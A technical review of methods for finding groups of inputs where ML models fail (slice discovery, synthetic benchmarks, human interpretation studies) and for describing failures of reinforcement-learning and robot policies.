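The evidence is mixed on which network should supply the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that on photographs, CLIP embeddings beat the classifier's own by nearly 15 points in the share of a group's ten most typical members that belonged to the planted slice. But BiT, a large network trained on images alone, did just as well. CLIP beat BiT on photographs only when the researchers simulated a classifier's predictions instead of training one.

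Sohoni and colleagues found that BiT embeddings worked much better than the classifier's own on photographs of faces. Blond men made up at least 93% of the relevant cluster with BiT, but as little as 14% with the classifier's embeddings. On the other three datasets, the classifier's embeddings worked better.

The cause of the failure probably explains much of this. A classifier that relies on chest drains has to represent them in its own embeddings, and Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP's lead was much smaller for such correlations. A classifier that has seen few examples of a subclass may never have learned to distinguish it, but an outside network might have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took an image. If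 that variation still causes errors, the classifier's own embedding is unlikely to reveal it. A developer doesn't know the cause in advance, so it makes sense to try both kinds of embedding.

### Coherence as a shared cause in the training data

All the methods so far assume that inputs with similar embeddings share a describable trait. Since 2023, researchers have proposed more explicit definitions of coherence, which differ on which inputs belong together.

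For Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, a group is coherent if its members are "wrong for the same reason", meaning that the same training examples influenced them. Influence estimates how much the loss on a test example z would change if developers removed a training example z′ and retrained the model:

influence(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

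InfEmbed groups examples by how training examples influence the model's loss on them. It calculates influence from the gradient ∇L, which describes how the loss on an example responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and the Hessian H, which describes how the loss curves. Listing the influence of every training example would take one number per training example, so InfEmbed compresses the list to about 100 numbers and then applies k-means.

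InfEmbed has no separate weight on errors because the gradient already contains one. In the simplest case, which uses only the model's last layer and ignores H, the similarity of two test examples is

(y − p)·(y′ − p′) × (x·x′)

where x is the embedding, y the true label written as zeros and ones, and p the predicted probabilities. Suppose there are two classes. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on both examples, the first factor is 0.02. If it gives the correct class only 0.1 on both, the factor is 1.62, or 81 times as large. Confident successes therefore bunch together near zero, while the errors spread out and form clusters.

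InfEmbed sorts errors well, but its clusters contain few successes. On 7,600 news articles, the classifier made 475 errors. Nine of InfEmbed's groups contained 452 articles with an accuracy of 3%, so they held about 92% of all the errors. One group had 45 business stories, all misclassified as world news, perhaps because they named countries. Without a count of similar stories that the classifier got right, the group describes a failure mode but doesn't give the failure rate for such stories. InfEmbed also needs the true label to compute an embedding, so it can't place a new input in a group before the outcome is known.

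InfEmbed is useful because it identifies training examples that contributed to an error. In one test on photographs, one group contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that most harmed the model's predictions on this group all showed clock hands, which resemble thin snakes.

### Coherence as closeness

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define coherence without using the causes of errors. They connect each input to its k nearest neighbours in the embedding space. A group's compactness is the average number of these neighbours that also belong to the group. Their method, MCSD, looks for a group of limited size that maximises

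total loss + λ × (number of neighbour links inside the group)

In the nine invented runs, with k = 2, all eight links from the four date-field runs stay inside the group, so its compactness is 2. The four failures have only three links among them, so their compactness is 0.75, because the neighbours of the failed news article are successful articles. If each failure counts as a loss of 1, the date-field group scores 3 + 8λ and the group of failures scores 4 + 3λ, so MCSD selects the date-field group when λ is above 0.2. MCSD keeps the successful run in that group because removing it would break several links, and this gives some protection against the selection effect.

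Yu and colleagues support their definition by showing that compactness rises as a group becomes more specific, such as from blond people to blond men, whereas the variance of the embeddings, which should fall, sometimes rises. They also use compactness to compare methods, which favours MCSD because it is the only one that directly maximises compactness. Their examples are more convincing. In street images, MCSD found a group of pedestrians at night, for whom a detector's average precision was 53.8%, compared with 71.4% overall. The images with the highest individual losses had no obvious common pattern.

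### Coherence as shared mistakes about named concepts

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that a phrase chosen by an outside network may be unrelated to why the model failed. They use concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "water background", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the wrong predictions and clusters the errors by the model's confidence that each concept was present. A group is coherent if its members share the same true concepts and the same mistakes about them.

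In one group of errors on the Waterbirds dataset, the model misclassified landbirds as waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size", a concept that belongs to waterbirds about 94% of the time. This description is more useful than "landbirds over water", because the model classified about 80% of landbirds over water correctly.

The group of snakes and clocks shows how much the three definitions differ. InfEmbed groups them because the same training images influenced both. MCSD probably would not, since snakes and clocks are rarely close neighbours in an embedding. CB-SLICE could find the group only if "long thin shape" were on its list of concepts. The group would help a developer repair the training data, but it would be hard to use for predicting where the model will fail next.

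### Benchmark results

Wang et al. and Yu et al. both compared their methods with Domino on the benchmark from the Domino paper. The table shows precision-at-10 on photographs, which is the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to the planted slice.

| Test | Method | Rare subclass | Misleading correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Domino | 40% | 45% | 60% |
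| Wang and colleagues | InfEmbed | 65% | 55% | 67% |
| Yu and colleagues | Domino | 52.5% | 36.2% | 51.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | MCSD | 61.1% | 47.4% | 60.6% |

InfEmbed and MCSD both beat Domino, but Domino's scores differ by 8 to 13 points between the two papers, so the table can't show which new method is better. PlaneSpot came last in all three columns of the MCSD study, with 18.1% on rare subclasses, although it had found the most planted weaknesses in its own authors' tests. On a version of the synthetic-image benchmark from those tests, InfEmbed had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot (91% vs. 85%) but also a higher false discovery rate (15% vs. 7%).

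Precision-at-10 ignores everything in a group beyond the top ten, so it can overstate how well the group matches the planted slice. Konforti and colleagues also report how much of the whole group belongs to the slice. On Waterbirds, 72% of Domino's top ten belonged to the slice, but only 17% of its whole group did. For CB-SLICE, the figures were 78% and 70%. Across four datasets, CB-SLICE's precision-at-10 ranged from 78% to 100%, and it was best or statistically tied for best on each. Part of its advantage comes from receiving only errors, so successes can't dilute its groups. It also needs a model built around concepts and a reliable list of those concepts, which requires some of the labelling that embeddings were meant to avoid.

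### What an agent would require

Researchers built these methods for models that make one prediction per input, mostly classifiers, and none of the seven papers tests an agent. Each method needs something besides an embedding, and an agent may not provide it:

| Method | What it needs | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | The true class of each input | Replace with a known task type, or cluster all runs together |
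| Spotlight, MCSD | A loss for each input | Use the failure label or the lost reward |
| Domino | A true label and a prediction | Replace both with the failure label |
| PlaneSpot | Confidence in the correct class | Use the success rate over repeated runs |
| InfEmbed | Gradients and training data | Available only to those who train the model |
| CB-SLICE | A model that predicts named concepts | Train a separate model and list the concepts |

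Spotlight and MCSD are the easiest to transfer to agents. They mainly lose detail, because an agent's failure label is often just pass or fail, while a classifier's loss also measures how badly it failed. Running each task several times recovers some of that detail, as long as the analysis treats the repeated runs of a task as one unit.

The developer also has to decide what to embed. An image classifier receives one image, but an agent's run includes an instruction, a starting state and many observations and actions. d'Eon and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem with a model that answers questions about a passage. The model produces a separate embedding for each token, and it wasn't clear which one should represent the whole example. They used the embedding of a special marker token and found little structure beyond broad topics.

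The failure label usually covers the whole run, even if one step caused the failure. A similar problem arises with images that contain many objects. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that several methods group individual objects but still calculate the error over the whole image, which limits how precisely they can locate a weakness. Embedding each step of a run separately would have the same problem, because every step of a failed run, including the correct ones, would count as a failure.

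Similarity is harder to define when runs differ in length. The simplest solution is to average the embeddings of all the steps, but the average ignores order. An agent that saves a file and then deletes the old copy gets the same average as one that performs those two steps in reverse. Averaging also dilutes brief events. A single step that fills in a date field contributes a sixth of the average in a run of 6 steps and a sixtieth in a run of 60, so two runs with the same fault in that step may end up far apart. Embedding the full transcript may group runs by length, and since failed runs are often longer, a cluster of long runs could look like a failure region.

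Some researchers have avoided these problems by clustering summaries of robot failures or written explanations of what went wrong in an agent's run, but these are available only after the failure. To get a failure region, a developer can embed only what is known before the run, such as the instruction and the starting page. Every run then has one embedding of the same kind, whatever its length, and the developer can assign new tasks to a group before the agent attempts them. This method would miss a date field that first appears on the fourth page, unless the developer can inspect the website in advance.

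## Testing slice discovery against known errors and human readers

Precision-at-10 ignores any extra groups a method reports, and the benchmark behind most of those scores plants only one weakness in each model. The scores therefore give little information about how many reported regions are false or how many true ones a method misses. The team that developed PlaneSpot ran two studies that come closer to measuring these errors. In the first, Plumb and colleagues planted every failure region, so they could count both the false regions and the missed ones. In the second, Johnson and colleagues showed slices to people and checked whether the conclusions those people drew about the model were true.

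### SpotCheck

SpotCheck, the test by Plumb and colleagues, generates simple images of squares, rectangles, circles and text that vary in size, colour and texture. A classifier is trained to predict whether an image contains a square. To plant a failure region, the researchers choose five to seven conditions, such as "noisy background, orange square, striped square, text present", and give every matching training image the wrong label. The classifier then gets nearly all images in the planted regions wrong and about 99% of the others right, so the planted regions are essentially all of its failure regions.

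Plumb and colleagues built 100 such classifiers with one to three regions each and let every method return up to ten groups. Besides PlaneSpot, Spotlight and Domino, they tested Barlow, which uses a decision tree to predict errors from an embedding.

| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic images | False discovery rate, synthetic images | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
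| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The low false discovery rates leave out every classifier on which the method found no true region. PlaneSpot's average discovery rate of 0.88 means that there were at most 12 such classifiers out of 100. For Barlow, there may have been as many as 57. In the worst case, where every region reported on those classifiers was false, the false discovery rates would be about 0.14 for PlaneSpot and 0.58 for Barlow. Little can therefore be concluded from Barlow's reported rate of 0.03.

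The rates also cover only the highest-ranked reports needed to reach the discovery rate. If a method's first two reports covered everything it would find, the other eight did not count against it, but a developer who doesn't know the true regions can't tell where to stop reading.

### What made regions hard to find

When a classifier had more failure regions, all four methods found a smaller share of them and had higher false discovery rates. Every method except Spotlight also did worse when regions were defined by more conditions. Each extra condition roughly halves the number of matching images, so a region with seven conditions is about a quarter the size of one with five. All four methods were also worse at finding regions that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image.

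Many misses happened because a method merged several true regions into one group. Plumb and colleagues checked which groups contained the images from missed regions. For PlaneSpot, 57% were in merged groups and 42% were in groups diluted with too many images from outside any region. For the other three methods, merged groups contained 33% to 39% of these images.

Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten classifiers with the most merging. For eight of them, the true regions were easy to tell apart by eye, so the fault was in the clustering step rather than the embedding.

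Merging also distorts the false discovery rate. A group drawn equally from two true regions has a precision of 0.5 for each, so it counts as false even if the classifier gets every image in it wrong. But if those are the classifier's only two regions, the method counts as finding nothing, and the classifier is left out of the calculation.

Sometimes the same failures also have two equally good descriptions. Suppose a web agent fails on every task that is long or has a date field, and each property applies independently to half of the tasks. The failures can be described as "long tasks" and "short tasks with a date field", or as "tasks with a date field" and "long tasks without one". If the official list uses the first description, a method that reports the second gets a discovery rate of zero. SpotCheck avoids this by requiring any two planted regions to have opposite values on at least two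 attributes. As a result, its regions never overlap, though real ones often do.

Plumb and colleagues also tuned each method on 20 extra classifiers whose regions they knew, which developers won't have. On those classifiers, PlaneSpot's discovery rate ranged from 0.57 to 0.95 depending on the weight it gave to errors, and Spotlight's ranged from 0.48 to 0.88 depending on its minimum size. Two Spotlight settings tied at 0.88, but one was better at finding broad regions and the other at finding narrow ones, so a single setting may not suit all the regions in a model.

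### From shapes to photographs

Plumb and colleagues repeated the test on about 100,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. The classifiers had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted regions were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Discovery rates fell sharply even though the matching thresholds were looser (0.5 instead of 0.8). PlaneSpot found about half of the planted regions, and Spotlight fell from second place to third, behind Domino. Further experiments linked part of that change to Domino's use of CLIP embeddings.

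The researchers couldn't calculate a false discovery rate here, because a classifier trained on photographs also has weaknesses that nobody planted.

Planting regions was also less reliable. Classifiers were less likely to learn the narrow faults, and only 65 of the 90 learned all the faults intended for them. Dropping the other 25 therefore left a set with a larger share of broad regions, which are easier to find. When Plumb and colleagues varied the number and breadth of the regions separately, both effects from the synthetic images reappeared.

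### What people read into the slices

These methods output a set of images, and a person has to work out what the images have in common. Johnson and colleagues tested this step with 15 computer science students. They used the mistakes their classifier made on COCO photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli, rather than planting errors.

Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs. The sets came from Domino, PlaneSpot, or random samples of the classifier's errors, and the students did not know which. For each set, they described a group of photographs on which the classifier seemed to do badly. The researchers searched for other photographs that matched the description and measured the classifier's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if that accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of photographs of the same object.

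The students wrote 180 descriptions, of which 136 had at least 15 matching photographs and could be tested. The published totals imply these counts:

| Source of the photographs | Testable descriptions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| PlaneSpot | 41 | 20 (49%) |
| Random errors | 51 | 18 (35%) |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors (p = 0.0007). That result is probably less certain than it looks, because the analysis treats the descriptions as independent even though three students described each set and each student wrote 12 descriptions. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors could easily be chance (p = 0.38), and the difference between Domino and PlaneSpot was not quite significant (p = 0.059).

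PlaneSpot had a false discovery rate of 2% on synthetic images, but half of the conclusions that people drew from its output were wrong. The two figures measure different things, since a person can misread a good group. The second figure is more relevant to a developer who has to act on a description.

The share of correct descriptions depends heavily on how the researchers find the test photographs. They ranked candidates with CLIP, which tends to place clear, typical pictures at the top. The classifier recognised 88% of the broccoli in the photographs CLIP ranked highest, but only 58% of all the broccoli. To allow for this, the researchers also used CLIP to choose the comparison sample in the main analysis. Comparing against all photographs of the object instead reduced the share of correct descriptions across all sources from 51% to 37%. A third procedure, which favoured photographs that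 fitted the description better than they fitted the object's name alone, raised it to 68%. Domino had the highest share and random errors the lowest under all three procedures, but the study can't determine precisely how often a description is wrong.

The students also disagreed with each other. All three readers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different descriptions. The standard for agreement was lenient, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two judges said so. In a pilot study, some students described a single slice as two groups joined by "or", which may have been an accurate reading of a merged slice. Students in the main study were told to name only one group.

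### Coherence and the selection effect

Researchers often judge a slice by its coherence, and by that standard both methods did well. On average, the students' descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs from a Domino or PlaneSpot slice, compared with 9 of the 20 random errors. But descriptions that fitted more photographs were no more likely to be correct. The rank correlation between the number of matching photographs and the performance gap was 0.08. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. With 85 descriptions, a correlation of up to about 0.3 is still possible, so coherence may still be a weak sign of correctness.

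Johnson and colleagues suspect the selection effect is responsible. The example of zebras with people, which the classifier gets right 90% of the time, shows how this could happen. Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 such photographs and the classifier's overall accuracy is also 90%. These photographs are not a failure region, but they include 100 errors, enough to fill five slices of 20 in which every photograph shows a zebra with people and every prediction is wrong. Suppose another group has a failure rate of 60% but only 30 photographs. It is a real failure region, but because it is so small, it has only 18 errors. A slice of 20 errors would have to include two unrelated ones, so it would look less coherent than the slices of zebras with people.

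A simple formula shows how much the effect can hide. If a method collects every failure in a group but only a share s of the successes, a group with a true failure rate f appears to have a failure rate of

f / (f + s × (1 − f))

| True failure rate | All successes included (s = 1) | One in ten included (s = 0.1) | None included (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (zebras with people) | 10% | 53% | 100% |
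| 60% (the web agent's date fields) | 60% | 94% | 100% |
| Nearly 100% (a SpotCheck region) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 100% |

SpotCheck can't detect the selection effect because its planted regions contain almost no successes for a method to leave out. This may partly explain why PlaneSpot did well on SpotCheck but much worse with human readers.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites the human study when it warns that models often do not underperform on the whole concept behind a slice. Its tool, SemSlicer, starts with a written description and tries to collect every example that fits, including those the model gets right. The paper presents this as a complement to slice discovery, which supplies the descriptions to check.

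### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

SpotCheck's faults differ from natural ones in severity, in cause and in how few other errors surround them. The classifier makes almost no mistakes outside the planted regions, so little can mislead a search for errors. The planted faults come from mislabelling every image in one narrow group, which rarely happens in a real dataset. Plumb and colleagues tried less extreme ways of planting faults on 50 further configurations. Mislabelling half of a region's images worked in 36 of them, and mislabelling 30% worked in only 5. Leaving the region out of the training data never worked, because the classifier handled the unfamiliar combinations anyway. They chose full mislabelling because it was reliable, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the resulting faults resemble natural ones.

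A method's score on one kind of fault is a poor guide to how it will do on another. PlaneSpot led on SpotCheck, did worse than Domino with human readers, and came last when Yu and colleagues tested it on a different benchmark. Domino's results vary just as much. In *GH-ESD*, all ten of its highest-ranked images belonged to the known weakness on the bird photographs in Waterbirds, but only about a quarter did on NICO++, another set of photographs with planted correlations.

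Two recent papers directly compare planted and natural failures in language-model agents, although they test methods for locating the cause of a failure, not methods for finding regions. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 located 54.5% of natural failures, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies located 20.0%. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on planted failures, which made up about two thirds of the test set, and the two methods tied overall. Much of the difference between planted and natural failures may come from the tasks, since every coding failure was planted and most other agent failures were natural. But in a separate set of 468 agent failures, a word-based classifier beat one based on transcript structure only when the failures were planted. Planting an error apparently leaves traces in the wording that natural errors lack.

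*DataTrace* (2026) is somewhat more reassuring. It tested three OpenAI models on faults in data-processing systems, and the models ranked in the same order on planted and natural faults. However, the natural set contained only ten incidents, and the two sets had no fault types in common. Almost all the natural faults were logic errors that produced no error message.

### Later tests on newer systems

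Later papers have cited the human study without repeating it. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) use it to argue that a program should label images with attributes before searching for slices, so that every slice comes with a description. This makes the slices easier to read, but they did not test whether people draw correct conclusions from them.

*GH-ESD* comes closest to a SpotCheck for natural errors. Its developers collected the mistakes of four object detectors, and three experienced researchers sorted them into 21 kinds, such as missing a bicycle that is partly hidden by a person. Annotators spent 1,500 hours marking the matching cases. The benchmark then compared two methods that use recent language models to describe slices:

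| Method | Slices reported | Reported slices that match no known one | Known slices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 102 | 26% | 90% |
| HiBug2 | 3,666 | 64% | 71% |

HiBug2 would leave a developer with more than 2,300 irrelevant slices, yet its precision-at-10 was 0.63, close to GH-ESD's 0.73. *GH-ESD* reports that earlier work on slice discovery used precision-at-10 more often than any other measure.

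The GH-ESD figures are probably too optimistic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also helped write GH-ESD's descriptions, judged whether those descriptions matched the experts' list. The developers also replaced all predictions outside the 21 groups with the correct answers. The remaining failures are natural, but the detectors make no other errors that could produce false regions, and the test can't measure whether a method finds anything the experts overlooked.

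For language models, *EvalTree* (2025) defined ten weaknesses for a set of mathematics problems and ten for a set of chatbot requests. It then simulated results in which the affected items tended to score lower, so these planted weaknesses are milder than SpotCheck's. Its method recovered them better than two alternatives at most lengths of the list of reported weaknesses. The score counts affected items instead of weaknesses, so a method can do well by finding the large weaknesses even if it misses the small ones. *EvalTree* also searched for weaknesses in the real results of several language models and measured performance on held-out items. This guards against the selection effect and requires no planted faults, but it can't show how many weaknesses the search missed.

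## Describing where trained policies fail

A simulator search can return thousands of crashes, but to repair the policy, a developer needs to know what the crashes have in common. Researchers have extracted descriptions from failed episodes (runs of a trained policy) using rules, written explanations and the policy's own internal signals. A developer can rely more on a description if the researchers also counted successful episodes, tested the description on new episodes, and showed that repairing the described problem reduced failures.

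### Rules built on the policy's value estimates

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined a search for failures with rules that describe them. Their program, STARLA, tests policies trained by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total reward likely to follow each action. They tested it on two agents, one for Cart-Pole and one for Mountain Car. A Cart-Pole episode counted as a failure if the cart ran off the track, but not if the pole fell. A Mountain Car episode counted as a failure if the car crossed the left edge.

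Rule learners need attributes that recur across episodes, and exact states almost never do. STARLA therefore groups states that the policy values alike. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same abstract state if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉

Here Q is the estimated value, the brackets mean rounding up, and d sets how coarse the grouping is. With d = 1, a state whose two actions have values of 20.3 and 18.7 falls into the same abstract state as one with values of 20.9 and 18.2, because both round up to 21 and 19. Each episode then becomes a row of yes/no attributes recording which abstract states it visited, regardless of order.

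The choice of d strongly affects how accurately a classifier can predict failures. On Cart-Pole, accuracy was 63% at d = 0.005 (195,073 abstract states), 97% at d = 1 (1,035 states), and 77% at d = 100 (four states).

STARLA's search starts from 1,500 random episodes. It splices pairs of episodes at points where both visit the same abstract state, and occasionally alters a state slightly and runs the agent from there. It favours episodes with low rewards, a high predicted probability of failure, or actions the agent barely preferred to the alternatives. Finally, STARLA runs the most promising episodes to check that they really fail.

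With a budget of 5,441 episodes on Cart-Pole, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures and random testing found 1,789. With 2,948 episodes on Mountain Car, STARLA found 466 and random testing found 390. The agents therefore failed in 33% of random Cart-Pole episodes and 13% of random Mountain Car episodes, so the study provides little evidence about policies that rarely fail.

*DreamTest* (2026) identifies two flaws in how researchers evaluate such searches. Some searches rely on failure labels recorded during training, which may no longer hold for the finished agent, and some start from known failures and find them again. Both flaws could affect STARLA, whose failure predictor learned from 2,111 Cart-Pole episodes, 611 of them from the training phase. Because STARLA reruns its final episodes, outdated labels can misdirect the search but can't inflate the number of failures it reports. The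 bigger concern is that STARLA splices episodes together, so a new episode that takes its ending from a failed parent repeats the parent's failure.

### How accurate and how readable the rules are

To get rules, Zolfagharian and colleagues fitted decision trees to equal numbers of failed episodes from the search and successful episodes from random runs. They tested each tree on held-out episodes. On Cart-Pole, the median precision was 98.75%, the median recall 98.90%, and the median F1 score 98.85%. On Mountain Car, the medians were 96.25%, 93%, and 94.75%.

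These figures are probably too high for practical use, because a balanced dataset makes failures look more common than they are. At a true failure rate f,

precision = f × recall / (f × recall + (1 − f) × false alarm rate)

The Mountain Car figures imply that the rules flag about 3.6% of successful episodes. At that agent's natural failure rate of 13%, precision would fall from 96% to about 80%. If a policy failed once in 1,000 episodes, even rules as accurate as the Cart-Pole ones would be mostly wrong, since 93% of the episodes they flagged would be successes.

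The failures and successes also came from different sources, so a tree could partly learn to recognise spliced episodes instead of failing ones. Episodes with a common parent could appear in both the fitting and the test data. The failures from random testing would have been a cleaner test.

A developer can't act on a rule about numbered abstract states without knowing what those states represent. One Cart-Pole rule predicts failure when an episode visits abstract states 12 and 23 but never visits state 5. To interpret the rule, Zolfagharian and colleagues took the median position, speed, pole angle and angular velocity of the real states grouped under each number. States 12 and 23 describe a cart near the right edge with its pole leaning far to the right. The agent can save the pole only by pushing the cart further right, which takes it off the track. State 5 describes a cart right of centre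 with a less tilted pole, where the agent still has room to recover.

The translation worked because four numbers describe a Cart-Pole state and states to which the policy assigned similar values also turned out to be physically similar. Another policy could assign the same values to two very different situations, and the median would then describe neither. If a policy works from camera images, there is no meaningful median.

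Even after translation, the rule describes a moment shortly before the crash. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest using it to trigger an alarm, but it doesn't define a failure region because nobody knows before the run which abstract states the agent will visit. Some of those states may even be missing from the rule learner's training data, as an average of 209 were for the Cart-Pole agent. The researchers left retraining on the discovered failures to future work.

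*ORCAID* (2026) comes closer to testing its rules by intervention. It learns rules that imitate a policy, creates mirrored versions of them, and enforces the mirrored rules in place of the policy's decisions to find regions where the policy could do better.

### Categories inferred from recordings

Robots outside the laboratory produce recordings instead of tables of states. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), current robot policies are sensitive to object shape, lighting and the wording of instructions, and designers may be unable to anticipate the resulting failures. The failure categories therefore have to come from the recordings.

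Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, automated this in four steps:

1. Start at the frame where the failure happens and move outwards in both directions, keeping a frame only if its CLIP embedding differs enough from the last one kept.
2. Give these frames to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which describes the scene and infers a cause.
3. Have another language model, o4-mini, sort the written causes into named categories. It does this several times with differently worded prompts and then merges the results.
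4. Assign each failure to the categories that fit it, and set aside any that fit none.

RoboFail allowed a numerical check of the results. It contains 100 simulated and 30 real recordings of robots failing at kitchen tasks, which experts had sorted into eight failure modes. A language-model judge found that the causes inferred before clustering matched the experts' explanations for 76% of the simulated failures and 57% of the real ones.

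To compare the categories, a language model scored the similarity of every discovered category to every expert one, from 0 to 1. Two averages summarise the scores:

coverage = average, over expert categories, of the best match among discovered ones

precision = average, over discovered categories, of the best match among expert ones

The merged categories had a coverage of 1.00 and a precision of 0.92, compared with 0.90 and 0.82 for a single round of clustering. These measures resemble a discovery rate and the complement of a false discovery rate, but they compare category names instead of episodes. One broad category could match several expert ones, and the same model, o4-mini, wrote the categories and judged the matches. Sorting individual failures into the categories is a more demanding test. The method's F1 score on it was 85.5%, compared with 32.4% for assigning each explanation to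 the category with the nearest embedding.

### Car crashes and indoor collisions

Gupta and colleagues next applied the method to 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses. Humans were driving, so the videos are only a proxy for a driving policy's failures. The main categories included rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at intersections and unsafe lane changes. Rarer ones included poor visibility and static obstacles.

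In a study of indoor navigation, researchers recorded the collisions of a camera-guided robot in a simulated office. The categories of collision included thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and misjudged gaps.

The crash categories resemble a 2007 list from the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, and several of the indoor categories match failures earlier researchers identified by hand, such as glass doors and featureless walls. Gupta and colleagues judged this agreement by reading the lists and report no score for it. The crash result is also weak evidence of independent discovery, because the language models' training data probably included standard crash categories.

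The method uses only failures, so its categories are failure modes without failure rates. Nobody counted how often the robot passes featureless surfaces safely.

A separate experiment did test the categories on new episodes, including successful ones. Gupta and colleagues asked a language model to watch recordings and warn of impending failures, with and without the list of categories in its instructions:

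| F1 score of the warnings | Without categories | With categories |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, same dataset | 54.1 | 71.4 |
| Driving, different dataset | 69.6 | 77.9 |
| Indoor robot, same building | 67.4 | 77.2 |
| Indoor robot, different building | 40.5 | 50.0 |

The list improved the warnings in all four tests, so it contains information that applies to new episodes. But the model received the whole list at once, so the experiment can't show which categories are real. The study did not test the Volpe Center's list, which might have helped just as much with driving. The driving warnings came an average of 0.6 seconds ahead, too late to define a region in advance.

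### Names for a policy's internal features

A recording can show a gripper closing short of a bowl, but not whether the policy's error was in locating the bowl or in timing the grip. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a method that looks for the cause in the policy's internal features. It applies to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

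MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the policy's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For the policy OpenVLA, about 50 of the 16,384 features are active at a time. MIND names features using a list of possible concepts written in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". A feature gets a concept's name if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature fires and the feature fires in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true. The match must then meet both thresholds on new episodes.

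On OpenVLA, the names of dozens of features remained valid from new starting positions. Individual neurons, random directions and a dictionary made from an untrained copy of the policy yielded no valid names. However, the 5% minimum is so low that a "bowl grasped" feature could be inactive most of the time the robot is holding the bowl. This matters because MIND's explanations often depend on a feature having been inactive.

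For 12 of 14 movement concepts on OpenVLA, forcing features to stay on while the robot moved raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. On another policy, π0.5, forcing on the feature named for movement in one direction instead cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. A feature's name can therefore predict an action correctly and still mislead someone who tries to correct the policy by boosting that feature.

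To detect failures, MIND tracks how long each named feature stays on and how often it switches, and compares both with earlier successful and failed episodes. The baseline is a similar monitor that reads all the policy's activity at the same layers. The table gives the chance that a monitor scores a random failed episode above a random successful one (0.5 is guessing), with false alarms in brackets.

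| Policy and task | Named features | All activity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, "Spatial" tasks | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, "Object" tasks | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA, "Goal" tasks | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 (4%) | 0.60 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 (2%) | 0.63 (3%) |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| π0.5, physical robot, stove | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
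| π0.5, physical robot, cups | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

A monitor restricted to the named features, which people can read, is about as accurate as one that uses the full activity. On simulated π0.5 tasks, it caught 99% of failures, compared with 95% for the baseline, and raised the alarm a median of 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25. On the physical robot, neither monitor was clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the operator stopping each failing attempt after about two seconds, which left little of the failure to detect. A different version of the monitor caught 8 of 11 stove failures with one false alarm in 8 successes, but it was the best of several versions, so that result probably overstates its accuracy.

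Describing the failures proved much harder than detecting them. A language model turned MIND's record of each OpenVLA failure into a short diagnosis. The model's answers about events such as grasping and placing matched the record 85% to 89% of the time, but it named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, while a simple mechanical rule applied to the same record got 16. So a diagnosis can match the internal signals and still be wrong about what happened. The researchers attribute this to a lack of concepts covering some stages of the tasks.

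MIND uses successful episodes and tests its names on new episodes, which the taxonomy method does not do for individual categories. But MIND explains one episode at a time and does not group failures or test a repair.

### Why a cluster count is not a count of failure modes

*DISEIL* (Khanal, Kumar and Rana, 2026) groups failures to decide what a robot should learn next. In each round, the system runs the current policy, clusters the failures, requests one new demonstration aimed at a chosen cluster, and retrains the policy.

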